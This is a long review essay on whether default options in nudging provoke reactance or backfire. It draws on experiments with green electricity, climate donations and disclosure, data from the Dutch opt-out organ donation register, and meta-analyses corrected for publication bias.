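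Price alone can't explain why the green default did worse than active choice, since the price was the same in both. But participants who faced the green default still had their old plan to return to, so the extra $25 was a loss compared with what they had. Participants who faced the active choice had to imagine that the government had cancelled their old plan, so they had no existing arrangement to defend. Loss aversion could produce the difference without any resentment. The cancellation is also a problem for an explanation based on reactance, because cancelling somebody's electricity plan is surely more intrusive than enrolling them in a new one they can leave. Hedlin and Sunstein could answer that people resent being steered, and that an active choice does not steer them.

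In a trial with real offers, the default did far better. Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices* reports that researchers offered nearly 42,000 German households green electricity for about $21 extra a year. About 7% bought it when they had to opt in, and an estimated 70% kept it when it was already selected. Even if all of the 7% had rejected the default in protest, the loss would have been much smaller than the gain. The trial doesn't directly contradict Hedlin and Sunstein, because it had no active-choice group and the extra cost was less than a tenth of what they described. It does show how much a hypothetical question can understate a default's effect. A British randomised experiment, described by IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University, also gave results at odds with most laboratory findings on green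 defaults.

Hedlin mentions two cases of real behaviour that seem to support reactance. An analysis of 13 million New York taxi rides found that when the payment screen suggested higher tips, the average tip rose but fewer passengers tipped at all. Hedlin thinks some passengers refused out of reactance. Poor fit might also explain some refusals, since a passenger who wanted to leave 10% and saw only buttons for larger amounts might have found it easier to leave nothing. In a Californian energy-saving programme, Costa and Kahn found suggestive evidence that some automatically enrolled households opted out and used more electricity than before. The increased use is harder to explain by inconvenience.

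### Defaults, recommendations and mandates

Bruns and Perino (2023), in *The role of autonomy and reactance for nudging*, measured the perceived threat to freedom that Arad and Rubinstein, and Hedlin and Sunstein, had to infer. In an experiment on contributions to climate protection, participants felt that a default threatened their freedom more than a recommendation of the same course of action did, but less than a mandate did. Brehm's theory predicts this order, and the result is direct evidence that a default can feel like a threat even though people are free to change it. Other experimenters, who told people openly about a default, have found little sign of this feeling.

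In an earlier experiment, reported in *Point at, nudge, or push private provisions of a public good?*, the same two economists found that a default, a recommendation and a mandatory minimum each made people more likely to give the amount it specified (Bruns and Perino, 2021). But they found no evidence that the default or the recommendation changed the average contribution. The default also worked less well the more intrinsically motivated people were, meaning the more they gave of their own accord.

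In the doctoral thesis *Environmental Policy*, which includes an earlier version of this experiment, Bruns (2019) used a baseline contribution to gauge that motivation. Participants first decided how much to give without any intervention, and Bruns then tracked how their contributions changed. Among highly motivated people, the default could reduce contributions compared with either a recommendation or a mandatory minimum. These people would have protected the climate anyway, so their reduced contributions count towards a net backfire.

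In the earlier experiment, the most committed contributors gave less under the default than under the mandatory minimum. A threat to their freedom doesn't explain this difference, because participants in the 2023 experiment found a mandate more threatening than a default. A simpler explanation is that generous people took the preselected amount as a sign of how much was enough and lowered their contributions to match it. A minimum doesn't imply that any amount is enough, because everyone understands that they may give more.

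Bruns and Perino also told some participants in the 2021 experiment who was behind the measure. Naming either experts or politicians made the interventions less effective. This supports Arad and Rubinstein's view that people may cooperate less with a policy when they know who is behind it. Dislike of politicians is unlikely to explain the result, since naming experts worked no better. In the thesis, though, Bruns judged the interaction between the default and its source to be negligible, so naming a source weakened the default no more than it weakened the recommendation or the mandate.

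## Experiments that told people about the default and measured their resentment

Critics of nudging have long suspected that defaults work only because people don't notice them. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that such techniques "typically work best in the dark". If a school tells students that it rearranged the cafeteria to improve their diet, he argued, the change may work less well. If an employer explains the psychology behind a plan that commits workers to saving part of their future raises, fewer may join. A 2011 House of Lords report favored, on ethical grounds, telling people directly, but warned that this might make the intervention less effective.

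Bovens expected defaults to become less effective when disclosed. According to reactance theory, disclosure could even make a default backfire overall, if enough people reject it in anger after learning that somebody is steering them. To test both predictions, an experiment needs groups with a disclosed default, an undisclosed default and no default, and it must ask people how they felt. Few experiments do all of this.

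### End-of-life care forms

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, averaging about 50 years old, to fill in an imaginary advance directive, a form that records which treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. The article reports 758 participants in one place and 1,027 in another. The preselected answers favoured prolonging life on some forms and comfort on others. Half the participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form and half afterwards.

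The defaults did not change people's overall goal, which for more than three-quarters of them was comfort. They did affect choices about five specific treatments, such as feeding tubes and dialysis. Among people who had not been warned, 47% chose comfort when it was the default and 30% when prolonging life was. Among people who had been warned, the figures were 51% and 41%. The warning reduced the gap from 17 points to 10, which gives Bovens some support. The smaller gap was still statistically significant for the average of the five treatments, but when each treatment was tested separately, it was significant only for dialysis.

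Slightly more people with the comfort default chose comfort when they were warned about the default, so the warning did not drive them away from it. Almost all of the change came from people who had the life-prolonging default and left it for comfort, which most participants preferred anyway. Warned participants also left fewer decisions to a relative or other representative, whichever default they had. This looks more like careful reading of the form than defiance.

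Everyone then completed a second form with no defaults. Those who had just learned that the first form had steered them could have undone its influence at no extra effort, but 47% of the comfort group still chose comfort, compared with 36% of the life-prolonging group.

Loewenstein and colleagues consider their test conservative because they told participants that other people had received the opposite default, so nobody could take the default as advice. But this also makes it a weak test of reactance, because assigning a default at random is hardly an attempt to influence anyone's choice, and participants therefore had little to resent. The researchers did not ask participants whether they felt resentment.

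### Donations for the climate

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) measured resentment in an experiment with real money, reported in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* They gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would give to a fund that buys and retires European carbon permits. The control group typed in an amount. The other four groups saw a button for giving €8 and another for giving a different amount. Three of these groups also read that the default might influence their decision, that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, or both.

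| Group | Average gift | Gave something | Gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 47% | 0% |
| Default, no message | €3.24 | 74% | 20% |
| Default, told of its influence | €2.49 | 67% | 7% |
| Default, told of its purpose | €2.92 | 72% | 15% |
| Default, told of both | €2.85 | 66% | 17% |

Students gave more under every version of the default than without one, although the difference was just marginally significant for those told only about its influence. The four default groups did not differ significantly from one another, but with only about 40 students in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The default's effect was nearly half smaller among students told only about its influence, which may be chance or the weakening that Bovens expected.

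After deciding, the students rated how much the default threatened their freedom and how angry or irritated it made them. They also completed the Hong scale of trait reactance. None of the messages raised the perceived threat or the anger, and students who scored high on the Hong scale responded to the messages much like everyone else. Bruns and colleagues compared the default groups only with one another, so their results suggest that disclosure added little resentment but don't show whether the default itself caused any. Anyone who had objected and given nothing had also already got their way before answering the questions.

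Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023), in *Nudging*, ran a similar experiment online with 623 participants. They asked people to divide €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation, and carried out one in ten of the decisions. In three groups, the full €10 was preselected as the donation. Two of these groups also read that the researchers had preselected the amount, based on scientific findings, to achieve the highest donations. One of the two saw this statement in bold.

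People gave an average of €4.13 without a default, €4.27 with the undisclosed €10 default, and about €4.90 with either disclosed version. None of the differences from the control group were significant. Because the undisclosed default barely raised donations, this experiment can't show whether a default still works after disclosure. It is evidence against defiance, though, because people who had just read that the researchers wanted to raise as much as possible for the foundation did not give less.

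Trait reactance had no overall effect on donations either, but Schütze and colleagues found an effect when they took decision time into account. Among people who decided slowly, those with higher trait reactance were more likely to leave the €10 default. They also tended to give nothing, mainly when the disclosure was in bold. This makes sense if people have to notice and think about an influence before they resist it. But participants set their own pace, so slow deciders may have differed from fast ones in other ways. The finding also rests on interactions among several variables in 370 people, so the analysis should be repeated on new data before anyone relies on it.

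### Green appliances and hurricane relief

The most thorough study of how people feel about a default they have just experienced comes from Sweden. Patrik Michaelsen and his colleagues Johansson and Hedesström ran three online experiments with 2,083 American crowdworkers, after exclusions. Michaelsen later reviewed this research in *Transparency and nudging* (2024).

In the first two experiments, participants imagined moving into a flat and choosing between a green and a standard version of ten appliances. Each green version would cost between $1 and $7 a month. Some participants started with all the green versions and could reject them, some started with the standard versions, and some had to answer yes or no for each appliance (active choice). In the second experiment, half of each group first read that the format could affect their choices, and in which direction.

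In the third experiment, participants received a real 20-cent bonus, which they could keep or give to hurricane relief. The default was to donate for some participants and to keep the money for others, and the rest had no default. As before, half of the participants read a disclosure.

After choosing, everyone rated the threat to their freedom on a scale from 1 to 9, using Dillard and Shen's four questions.

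| | Green or donation default | Active choice | Standard or keep default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green appliances chosen, first experiment | 6.75 | 4.23 | 3.38 |
| Green appliances chosen, second experiment | 7.46 | 4.72 | 4.14 |
| Donated the bonus | 44% | 36% | 26% |
| Felt threat, first experiment | 2.33 | 2.50 | 2.16 |
| Felt threat, second experiment | 2.36 | 2.27 | 2.35 |
| Felt threat, donation experiment | 2.95 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

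People whose default was green ended up with about twice as many green appliances as people who had to opt in. The default also led to more green choices than active choice did in all three experiments, so there was no net backfire. In Hedlin and Sunstein's survey, by contrast, active choice had led to more green choices than the green default when green electricity cost extra.

Felt threat in the appliance experiments stayed close to 2.4 in every format, with or without disclosure. In the donation experiment, it was about 0.4 points higher under the donation default than under the other formats. It was also about 0.3 points higher among people who read the disclosure, which is unsurprising because the disclosure told them that somebody might be influencing them. When asked whether they objected to the way the choice was presented, these participants averaged about 2.6 out of 9 under both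 defaults and 2.5 under active choice. It seems people recognised the attempt to influence them and mostly didn't mind.

An average can hide a small, angry minority, like the one Hedlin suspected in the green-electricity survey. The researchers looked at how the ratings were distributed and found no separate cluster of hostile participants under the green or donation default. Under the donation default, people who kept their bonus reported more threat than people who donated it, but the difference was about as large when keeping the money was the default, so it probably wasn't reactance to the donation default. Refusing a charity probably makes people feel somewhat pressured however the question is asked.

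### The noninferiority test

A study that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none, because it may have had too few participants. The researchers therefore pooled the three experiments and ran a noninferiority test, which checks whether the data can rule out a harm larger than some small margin. They compared the green and donation defaults with active choice, using 1,350 participants in all. They set the margin at 0.102 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a point on the threat scale, because this was the smallest difference they had an 80% chance of detecting.

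The default group scored 0.035 standard deviations higher on autonomy, meaning how much people felt in control of their choice (95% confidence interval −0.072 to 0.143). The whole interval lies above the margin of −0.102, so the data rule out a loss of autonomy larger than that. People under the default were also slightly more satisfied with their choice, by 0.131 standard deviations.

The default made people feel more threatened. Felt threat was 0.128 standard deviations higher under the default, about a quarter of a point, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.246. It failed the test because the researchers could not rule out an increase larger than their margin. They attribute this result mainly to the donation experiment, the only one with real money. They based the margin on the sample size, not on how much loss of autonomy would matter, so passing the test means only that any harm was too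 small for them to detect reliably.

These results make it unlikely that defaults of this kind provoke widespread resentment. They are weaker evidence about reactance itself, because the researchers did not ask about anger. People tend to see their decisions as their own, so high autonomy ratings are weak evidence that nobody was manipulated. This limitation matters more to the ethics of defaults than to backfire, since people who don't feel manipulated have no reason to rebel.

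### Weaknesses of the three experiments

Participants in the appliance experiments paid no actual rent, and the 20-cent bonus was a small amount to lose. But it was 40% of the fee for taking part, and people in a pilot study did several minutes of tedious, badly paid work to keep the same bonus. The charitable cause may matter more than the amount. The researchers collected the donation data in autumn 2017, when hurricane relief was prominent in the United States, and they acknowledge that sympathy for the victims may have reduced objections.

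In the first experiment, the researchers excluded participants who misremembered the format or their own choices. This left only 60 people with the green default and 115 in each of the other groups, mostly because people with the green default more often misreported how the choice had worked. They had to tick a box to refuse a green appliance, which is easy to misread. If the confused participants were also the annoyed ones, the exclusions hid some resentment. With 60 people in the green default group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, nearly a full point on the threat scale. The researchers clarified the instructions for the second experiment, which had more even groups and gave nearly the same results.

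Many people also failed to take in the disclosure. Of those who received it, 38% in the second experiment and 47% in the donation experiment could not answer a question about its content. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with only the people who had understood it. The appliance results changed very little. People with the green default still chose 7.3 green appliances, compared with 4.1 for people who had to opt in, and their felt threat was still about 2.4.

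Among people who understood the disclosure, the gaps in donation rates were no longer significant. In this group, 43% donated under the donation default, 42% under active choice and 35% when keeping the money was the default. This is the best evidence for Bovens in the three experiments. But hardly anyone seems to have left the donation default in protest, since the donation rate under it was almost the same as in the full sample. The gap narrowed because more people donated in the other two formats. People who read carefully may simply be more generous, and this analysis included only 313 people.

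Disclosure may also have told some people what they already knew. Michaelsen cites a study in which 71% of students noticed a default without being told about it, and two others in which about a third noticed without a disclosure and almost 60% with one. If many people noticed the undisclosed default, or many didn't read the disclosure, similar results in the two groups are weak evidence about how awareness of a default affects people.

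### When disclosure weakens a default

In his review, Michaelsen found only one experiment with a real choice in which disclosure clearly weakened a default. Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög let people donate part of a 50-cent bonus, and 62% donated when the default was undisclosed, compared with 50% when it was disclosed. When Steffel, Williams and Pogacar had people make a hypothetical choice of apartment amenities, disclosure reduced the number of luxury amenities they chose but not the number of environmentally friendly ones. People may have tolerated a default that served a good cause but resisted one that mainly raised their rent.

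Who discloses a default, and why, can matter as much as whether it is disclosed. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, asked online participants to pick a study to complete and preselected the category lasting 11 to 13 minutes. Pay was the same regardless of length. Some participants read an explanation of the default that the researchers said they were giving voluntarily, and others read the same explanation but were told the law required it. In the first of two experiments, 61% kept the default without disclosure, 57% after the compulsory disclosure and 94% after the voluntary one. The voluntary message was also larger and more colourful. When the researchers made the messages equally prominent, the shares were 44%, 53% and 71%.

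A simple reading of reactance theory predicts the opposite, that a more obvious attempt to influence people should provoke more resistance. This finding fits better with the idea that people treat a default as advice and judge the adviser's good faith. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers support this idea, since people thought a default-setter who volunteered the purpose was more sincere.

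The participants' dependence on the researchers is another possible explanation. In most of these experiments the researcher set the default and often benefited from it, and workers on online panels need researchers to approve their work. Michaelsen points out that these participants may simply learn from the disclosure what the researcher wants them to do. A citizen who learns what the government wants does not face this pressure and may have strong views about the government. Michaelsen found only one field experiment among the tests of disclosed defaults with real choices, and it concerned food.

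### Expecting to lose autonomy and losing it

People who read about defaults in surveys, like those of Yan and Yates, often consider them manipulative, while people who have just chosen under one mostly report that they felt free. To find out why, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, gave both kinds of participant the same choice. They asked people taking a short questionnaire whether they would do a version five minutes longer for no extra pay, and preselected the longer version for some of them.

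Among 451 people who only imagined the request, those with the default expected slightly less autonomy than those without it (3.80 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), but the difference was not significant. Among another 454 people who actually had to choose, 61% agreed to the longer version with the default and 45% without it, and the two groups felt equally autonomous.

The researchers then combined the two designs in a preregistered experiment with 1,322 people. Some participants imagined the choice and others made it. Some also read an explanation of how the default worked. Among those who imagined the choice, expected autonomy was 3.90 without a default, 3.78 with an unexplained default and 3.69 with an explained one. Only the explained default differed significantly from no default. Among those who made the choice, neither the default nor the explanation detectably changed how autonomous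 they felt.

Wachner and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in predicting feelings. Other research has found that people overestimate how strongly events will affect them and underestimate how well they will cope with unpleasant ones. People who read an explanation of a default focus on it, whereas people filling in a form are mostly thinking about whether they have five minutes to spare. Experience may not correct the mistake, because people who never notice a default don't learn that it did them no harm.

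The wording of the explanation may matter too. In the same researchers' 2020 studies of expectations, participants who read about a default on green electricity also read that people are usually unaware of such techniques. Their expected autonomy was 3.22, against 3.65 with no default. Without the sentence about awareness, it was 3.48, no longer significantly below the group without a default. So people may worry about being influenced without knowing it, though the difference between the two explanations was not quite significant.

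Another likely reason for the gap is that people who face a real preselected box can untick it, unlike people who only imagine one, and have just used that freedom when the researcher asks about it. Wachner and colleagues mention this possibility and for that reason did not compare the two kinds of participant directly. The evidence for a gap is therefore that the default lowered autonomy significantly in one set of groups and not in the other, which is weaker than a direct test of the difference.

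Another weakness of their preregistered experiment is that the default did not significantly raise the share who agreed to the longer questionnaire. That share was 43% without the default and 49% with it, whether or not it was explained, so the default may have been too weak to annoy many people. But the default had worked in their previous experiment, and people there did not feel less autonomous either. *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy* (2020), a separate online study by the same researchers with 905 participants, tested disclosure alone. According to Michaelsen, disclosure changed neither how autonomous people felt nor how much pressure they reported.

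## Refusals on the Dutch organ-donor register after the vote for opt-out

The defaults in those experiments took a few minutes or a few euros from people. In September 2016, the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a highly publicised bill that would treat every adult as an organ donor unless they objected. Refusals on the national donor register rose sharply within days, and writers on nudging have cited this as an example of reactance outside the laboratory.

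The opt-out default protects patients who are waiting for an organ, not the people it applies to, so it is paternalistic only in a loose sense. A person who rejects it gives up no protection of their own, which should make it easier to refuse in protest.

### The change in the law

Under a 1997 act, the Dutch government wrote to all adults asking them to record a choice. They could agree to donate, refuse, or leave the decision to relatives or a named person. Ten years later, 40% had recorded a choice (Jansen, Williment and colleagues, 2022, *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation*). Relatives decided for anyone without an entry.

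Pia Dijkstra, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, proposed the change to opt-out. The lower house passed her bill by 75 votes to 74 on 13 September 2016, and the Senate passed it by 38 to 36 on 13 February 2018, according to VBK's *Wetsvoorstel Orgaandonatie aangenomen door Eerste Kamer* (2018), a legal bulletin.

The law took effect on 1 July 2020, but the pandemic delayed the first letters until September. Over the following year, the government wrote to the seven million adults who had no entry. Those who ignored both the first letter and a reminder went into the register as having "no objection", which has the same legal force as a yes, and a third letter told them so. They could change the entry online at any time. Doctors still consult the family and respect its objections. Jansen and colleagues point out that the system resembles mandated choice, because the government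 asked everyone for an answer before applying the default.

### Three rises in refusals

The number of refusals was slowly falling before the first vote. These counts, in thousands, come from Statistics Netherlands' *Donorregistration; background characteristics, 2014-2022* and cover people aged 12 and over. "Consent" includes people who agreed to donate only some organs.

| Year | Consent | Refusal | No entry | Change in consent | Change in refusal |
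|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,483 | 1,582 | 8,822 | | |
| 2015 | 3,536 | 1,574 | 8,871 | +53 | −8 |
| 2016 | 3,604 | 1,556 | 8,917 | +67 | −18 |
| 2017 | 3,640 | 1,708 | 8,838 | +36 | +152 |
| 2018 | 3,696 | 1,900 | 8,688 | +56 | +192 |
| 2019 | 3,699 | 1,950 | 8,743 | +4 | +49 |
| 2020 | 3,829 | 2,325 | 8,332 | +130 | +375 |

The counts are not evenly spaced. The 2016 count dates from 1 January and the 2017 count from 1 March. The 2018 count must date from about the start of April, because DutchNews' *More people sign organ donation register but 31% say ‘no’* (2019) reports that the register grew by 57,000 in the last nine months of 2018, which matches the difference between the 2018 and 2019 totals.

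People made more than 117,000 changes to the register in September 2016, compared with fewer than 5,000 in September 2015, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trends in donor registration, 2016* (2017). Those figures include consents. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox's *Choice architecture 2.0* (2017) puts refusals alone in the month after the vote at roughly 40 times the earlier monthly level. In October, during the annual campaign to recruit donors, 50,000 people signed the register and 76% of them refused, according to DutchNews' *New Dutch organ donation drive results massive ‘no’ vote* (2016). In previous years almost nine in ten had agreed to donate.

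This first surge was largely over within six months. Refusals had risen by 152,000 by 1 March 2017, and DutchNews' *‘No organ donation’ registrations reach 170,000 since D66 bill was passed* (2017) shows little further growth by June. Just before the Senate vote in February 2018, *Steeds meer Nederlanders maken bezwaar tegen automatische orgaandonatie*, in the magazine LINDA., gave a total of 1,755,613 refusals, which implies an average rise of about 4,000 a month since March 2017.

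The Senate vote set off a second surge in refusals. Nearly 29,500 people joined the register straight afterwards, 24,500 of them to refuse, and more than 6,000 who already had an entry changed it to a refusal, according to DutchNews' *New organ donor law prompts flurry of 'no donation' registrations* (2018). By about April there were 1.9 million refusals, some 145,000 more than before the vote. The total then rose by about 5,000 a month for the rest of the year. Krijnen and colleagues are right that the first backlash was temporary, but refusals never resumed their pre-2016 decline.

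Refusals rose most in 2019, a year after the last vote, when the health ministry began a media campaign urging people to register a choice. That year, refusals rose by 375,000 and consents by 130,000. Probably more than half of the new refusals came in the last three months, since DutchNews' *More than half the population still have to register their organ donation* (2019) still reported only 2.1 million refusals in October.

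The number of registered consents never fell, but for a time it grew more slowly. It had risen by about 60,000 a year before the first vote. At that rate it would have grown by 180,000 between January 2016 and January 2019, but it grew by only 96,000. Some of the shortfall consists of donors who withdrew. Other people may have seen no need to register a yes if staying silent would soon have the same effect.

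### Who the refusers were

Krijnen and colleagues think it likely that some residents saw the bill as attempted coercion and opted out as a rebuke, but they did not measure this. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* treats the surge in refusals as reactance based on their account, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

The best evidence for protest is that some existing donors withdrew. They had already consented, so the bill would have changed nothing for them and they can't have been recording an old objection. NL Times' *Thousands de-register as organ donor after new law* (2016) reported 4,495 such withdrawals in the first days after the lower house voted. Another 6,000 people switched to a refusal after the Senate vote, though some of them may previously have left the decision to relatives. Together that is about 10,500 people, or 0.3% of those who had consented.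 More must have withdrawn in the following months, but even existing donors may have withdrawn because they had second thoughts about donation during the debate, rather than to defy the government.

The other refusers had a practical reason to act. Under opt-in, people who objected to donation but had never registered could count on doctors asking their relatives first, whereas the new law would treat their silence as consent. Dutch people interviewed for *Views on deceased organ donation in the Netherlands* expected the law to prompt those who did not want to donate to opt out. About four-fifths of those who recorded a refusal just after the Senate vote had no earlier entry, which fits this explanation, though protesters could equally well have had no earlier entry.

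The persistence of the refusals also seems to favour the view that people already preferred to refuse before the vote, since anger fades and anyone can change an entry online. But someone who refused in anger in 2016 could still be registered as a refuser through inertia, so a brief reaction could have a lasting effect.

Refusals rose unevenly across the population. Statistics Netherlands' *Donor register includes 6.3 million persons* (2018) reports that refusals among people with a Turkish migration background roughly doubled between 2016 and 2018, from 26,000 to 54,000, while the national total rose by 22%. Religious objections or distrust of the government could explain this. Among 18- and 19-year-olds, the share refusing rose from 4% in 2017 to 11% in 2018. People that young are unlikely to have held an unrecorded objection for long, so the debate itself probably influenced many of them.

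News coverage can increase refusals by reminding people that the register exists or by making them uneasy. LINDA. quotes Jan van Busschbach, a medical psychologist at Erasmus University, as saying that the discussion increased uncertainty and that many people who are in doubt refuse. Refusals were already unusually high in January 2018, before the Senate voted. England's largest spike, 295,000 refusals in a month, came five months before its opt-out law took effect in May 2020. Jansen and colleagues associate the spike with false stories on social media. Refusals in the month the law began were half that number.

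Responses to the letters the Dutch government sent in 2020 and 2021 give some idea of what unregistered people thought about donation. The government deliberately kept the accompanying campaign neutral. Between January 2020 and August 2021, refusals rose from 2.3 to 4.3 million and consents from 3.8 to 4.8 million, while 3.3 million people never answered. Refusals therefore grew twice as much as consents, and many of the people who refused after the votes would presumably have refused by 2021 anyway. This isn't a clean test, because the letters also announced the default and gave people who resented it another chance to protest. In England, where the government did not require everybody to register, only 4% had opted out by 2021. The difference is probably due more to the Dutch government asking everyone than to Dutch defiance.

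Wachner, Adriaanse and colleagues (2022), in *Does default organ donation registration compromise autonomous choice?*, surveyed a representative panel of 1,185 Dutch adults in spring 2021, while the government was still sending the letters province by province. On a five-point scale of perceived autonomy, people who had registered before the law averaged 4.20, those who had answered a letter 3.95, those still waiting for a letter 3.62, and those who had let the deadline pass 3.28. The last three groups felt more pressure to decide than the early registrants but did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no sign that receiving a letter added to the pressure.

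The survey can't distinguish refusals made in protest from refusals that reflect an older preference. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not ask which choice people had recorded, so every group mixes refusers and donors. People also weren't assigned to groups, and those who answered a letter were probably surer of their views to begin with. Those who had made no choice still had to rate statements such as "I deliberated this decision", which may explain some of their low scores.

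### Potential donors before and after

The register shows no sign of a net backfire. In January 2020, 3.8 million people had agreed to donate, and by August 2021, 8.1 million adults were registered with either a yes or "no objection". But registrations are a poor measure of backfire, because relatives could already consent for unregistered people under opt-in and can still object under opt-out.

The better measure is what happens when someone who is medically suitable to donate dies in intensive care. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) compiles records of these deaths. The first five rows show the register entries of potential donors whose registration doctors checked.

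| | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24% | 21% | 29% | 28% |
| No objection | | | 20% | 20% |
| No | 16% | 20% | 38% | 39% |
| Left to relatives or a named person | 8% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| No entry | 52% | 52% | 4% | 6% |
| Consent rate among families approached | 45% | 42% | 60% | 56% |

The two periods in the last row are not comparable, so the higher rate under the new law does not show that the law succeeded. Doctors now know that about four in ten potential donors have refused, and they no longer approach many of those families. Under opt-in, doctors approached many more families of people who would have refused, and those families' objections lowered the rate.

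Jansen and colleagues therefore also calculated consent as a share of all potential donors, including those who had registered a refusal. This share was 33.8% in 2017–2019 and 35.8% in 2022–2025. (Their table appears to swap the two Dutch periods, judging by its yearly totals.) The difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.995 to 1.128, so a gain of four percentage points is possible, but a loss of more than a fraction of a point is unlikely.

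The law could still have prevented some donations. Before it, about 23% of potential donors had registered a yes, but 34% had consent in the end. At least one in ten therefore had consent without a registered yes, mostly through relatives of people with no entry. If some people with no entry have since registered a refusal, their relatives can no longer consent. The new yes registrations and the "no objection" group made up for any such losses and perhaps slightly exceeded them.

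The default has been weaker than its legal force suggests, as families decline donation in more than half of the "no objection" cases. The director of the Dutch transplant foundation, quoted in Skipr's *NTS is blij met effect van wijziging donorwet*, said that people may trust such an entry as a sign that the person wanted to donate. Many relatives evidently don't trust it, and their doubts are reasonable because a person can get the entry by ignoring two letters. In England, a working group on donation advised against mentioning the opt-out law to grieving families, partly out of concern that it might provoke reactance, though the group had not established that it does.

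The number of actual donors rose to a record 360 in 2024, above the earlier peak of 269 in 2014. Little of this increase can be due to the law. Consents in intensive care rose from about 340 a year before the change to 420 a year after it, but most of that rise came from hospitals identifying 16% more potential donors a year than before. Doctors also began transplanting hearts from donors who had died of circulatory failure, and donations after euthanasia rose from 13 in 2022 to 34 in 2025.

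Dutch totals from before and after the law show no net backfire. They don't show what would have happened without the law, because the pandemic, the campaigns and new transplant techniques all arrived in the same years. They also don't show how many would-be donors refused in protest, because the records do not follow individuals from one system to the other.

England can't serve as a comparison group because it adopted opt-out within weeks of the Netherlands. Its overall consent rate fell from 37.0% to 35.6%, a significant drop, although hardly anyone had registered a refusal. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law was unlikely to be the cause, and public opinion of the health service worsened over the same period. Wales, which adopted opt-out in 2015 while England still had opt-in, allows a better test. Within three years, consent was twice as likely there as in England.

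## How strong and how replicable the findings are

Researchers could not tell from the Dutch totals how many would-be donors refused in protest, and most of the experiments on savings, donations and appliances had at most a few hundred people in each group. A meta-analysis can estimate an average effect more precisely than any single study, but it is still affected by the studies' faults, including selective publication by researchers and journals. Researchers have pooled dozens of experiments on whether defaults change choices, and a smaller number on how people respond to forceful messages. They have done much less on whether defaults make people angry enough to do the opposite.

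### The average effect of a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, more than half of them from the German trial of green electricity. They measured each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or 0.63 after adjusting for likely similarities among results from the same article. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, people picked an option 27 percentage points more often when it was preselected.

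Of 58 datasets, the default had a significant positive effect in 46, no significant effect in ten and a significant negative effect in two. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) contrast these results with earlier descriptions of default effects as "powerful and law-like". They are right that the effect is not a law, but the "many studies documenting null or negative" effects they describe amount to 12 datasets, and only two of those are clear reversals.

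All these figures compare opt-out with opt-in. Measuring net backfire requires comparing a default with what people would do without one, and Jachimowicz and colleagues left out studies that compared a default only with active choice. Their sample includes Hedlin and Sunstein's survey on green electricity, but comparing opt-out with opt-in captures only the green default's gain over the standard default. It leaves out the finding that, when green electricity cost more, fewer people chose it under the green default than under active choice.

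Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 default studies, a few of which tested active choice alongside both defaults. Evidence from these few weakly suggests that active choice gives results closer to the unwanted default than to the wanted one. If so, most of the 27 points would remain when the wanted default is compared with active choice, but Lemken did not pool the figures.

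Jachimowicz and colleagues also estimated that 98% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and probably worse in environmental ones. They also worked better where trained coders judged that people would take the default as advice or as the status quo. The coders' ratings of how hard it was to leave the default did not predict how well it worked, perhaps because few of the studies varied the difficulty. Accounting for all these factors lowered the unexplained share only from 98% to 92%. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that strong prior preferences weaken defaults, but they had no data on preferences to test this.

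### Correcting for unpublished studies

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled about 450 effects of nudges of every kind. The average effect was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and the average for defaults alone was 0.62. They also estimated that about 15% of interventions are likely to backfire. To get this figure, they assumed that true effects follow a bell curve, estimated its width and calculated how much of it lies below zero. It is therefore a prediction about nudges in general, not an observed rate for defaults.

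Mertens and colleagues found larger effects in small studies than in big ones, which is the usual sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. They calculated that correcting for moderate publication bias would lower the average effect size to 0.31 and correcting for severe bias would lower it to nearly zero, but they kept the uncorrected figure as their main result.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They averaged over several models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Some models estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published. Others use the relation between a study's precision and its effect to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when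 they used only the most precise result from each study.

Maier and colleagues made no separate estimate for defaults. Their closest estimate is for "structure" interventions, which include defaults along with changes to the range of options or their consequences. That average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 with the most precise results. Where about half of people choose an option, 0.12 is a change of about six percentage points and 0.23 about eleven. The article's title is too strong for this category, for which Maier and colleagues themselves call the evidence undecided. With the most precise results, the evidence favours a real average effect by about three to one. For interventions that only give people information, it favours no average effect by at least ten to one.

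Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they named defaults as one of the few exceptions to the title's claim, citing the 2019 meta-analysis.

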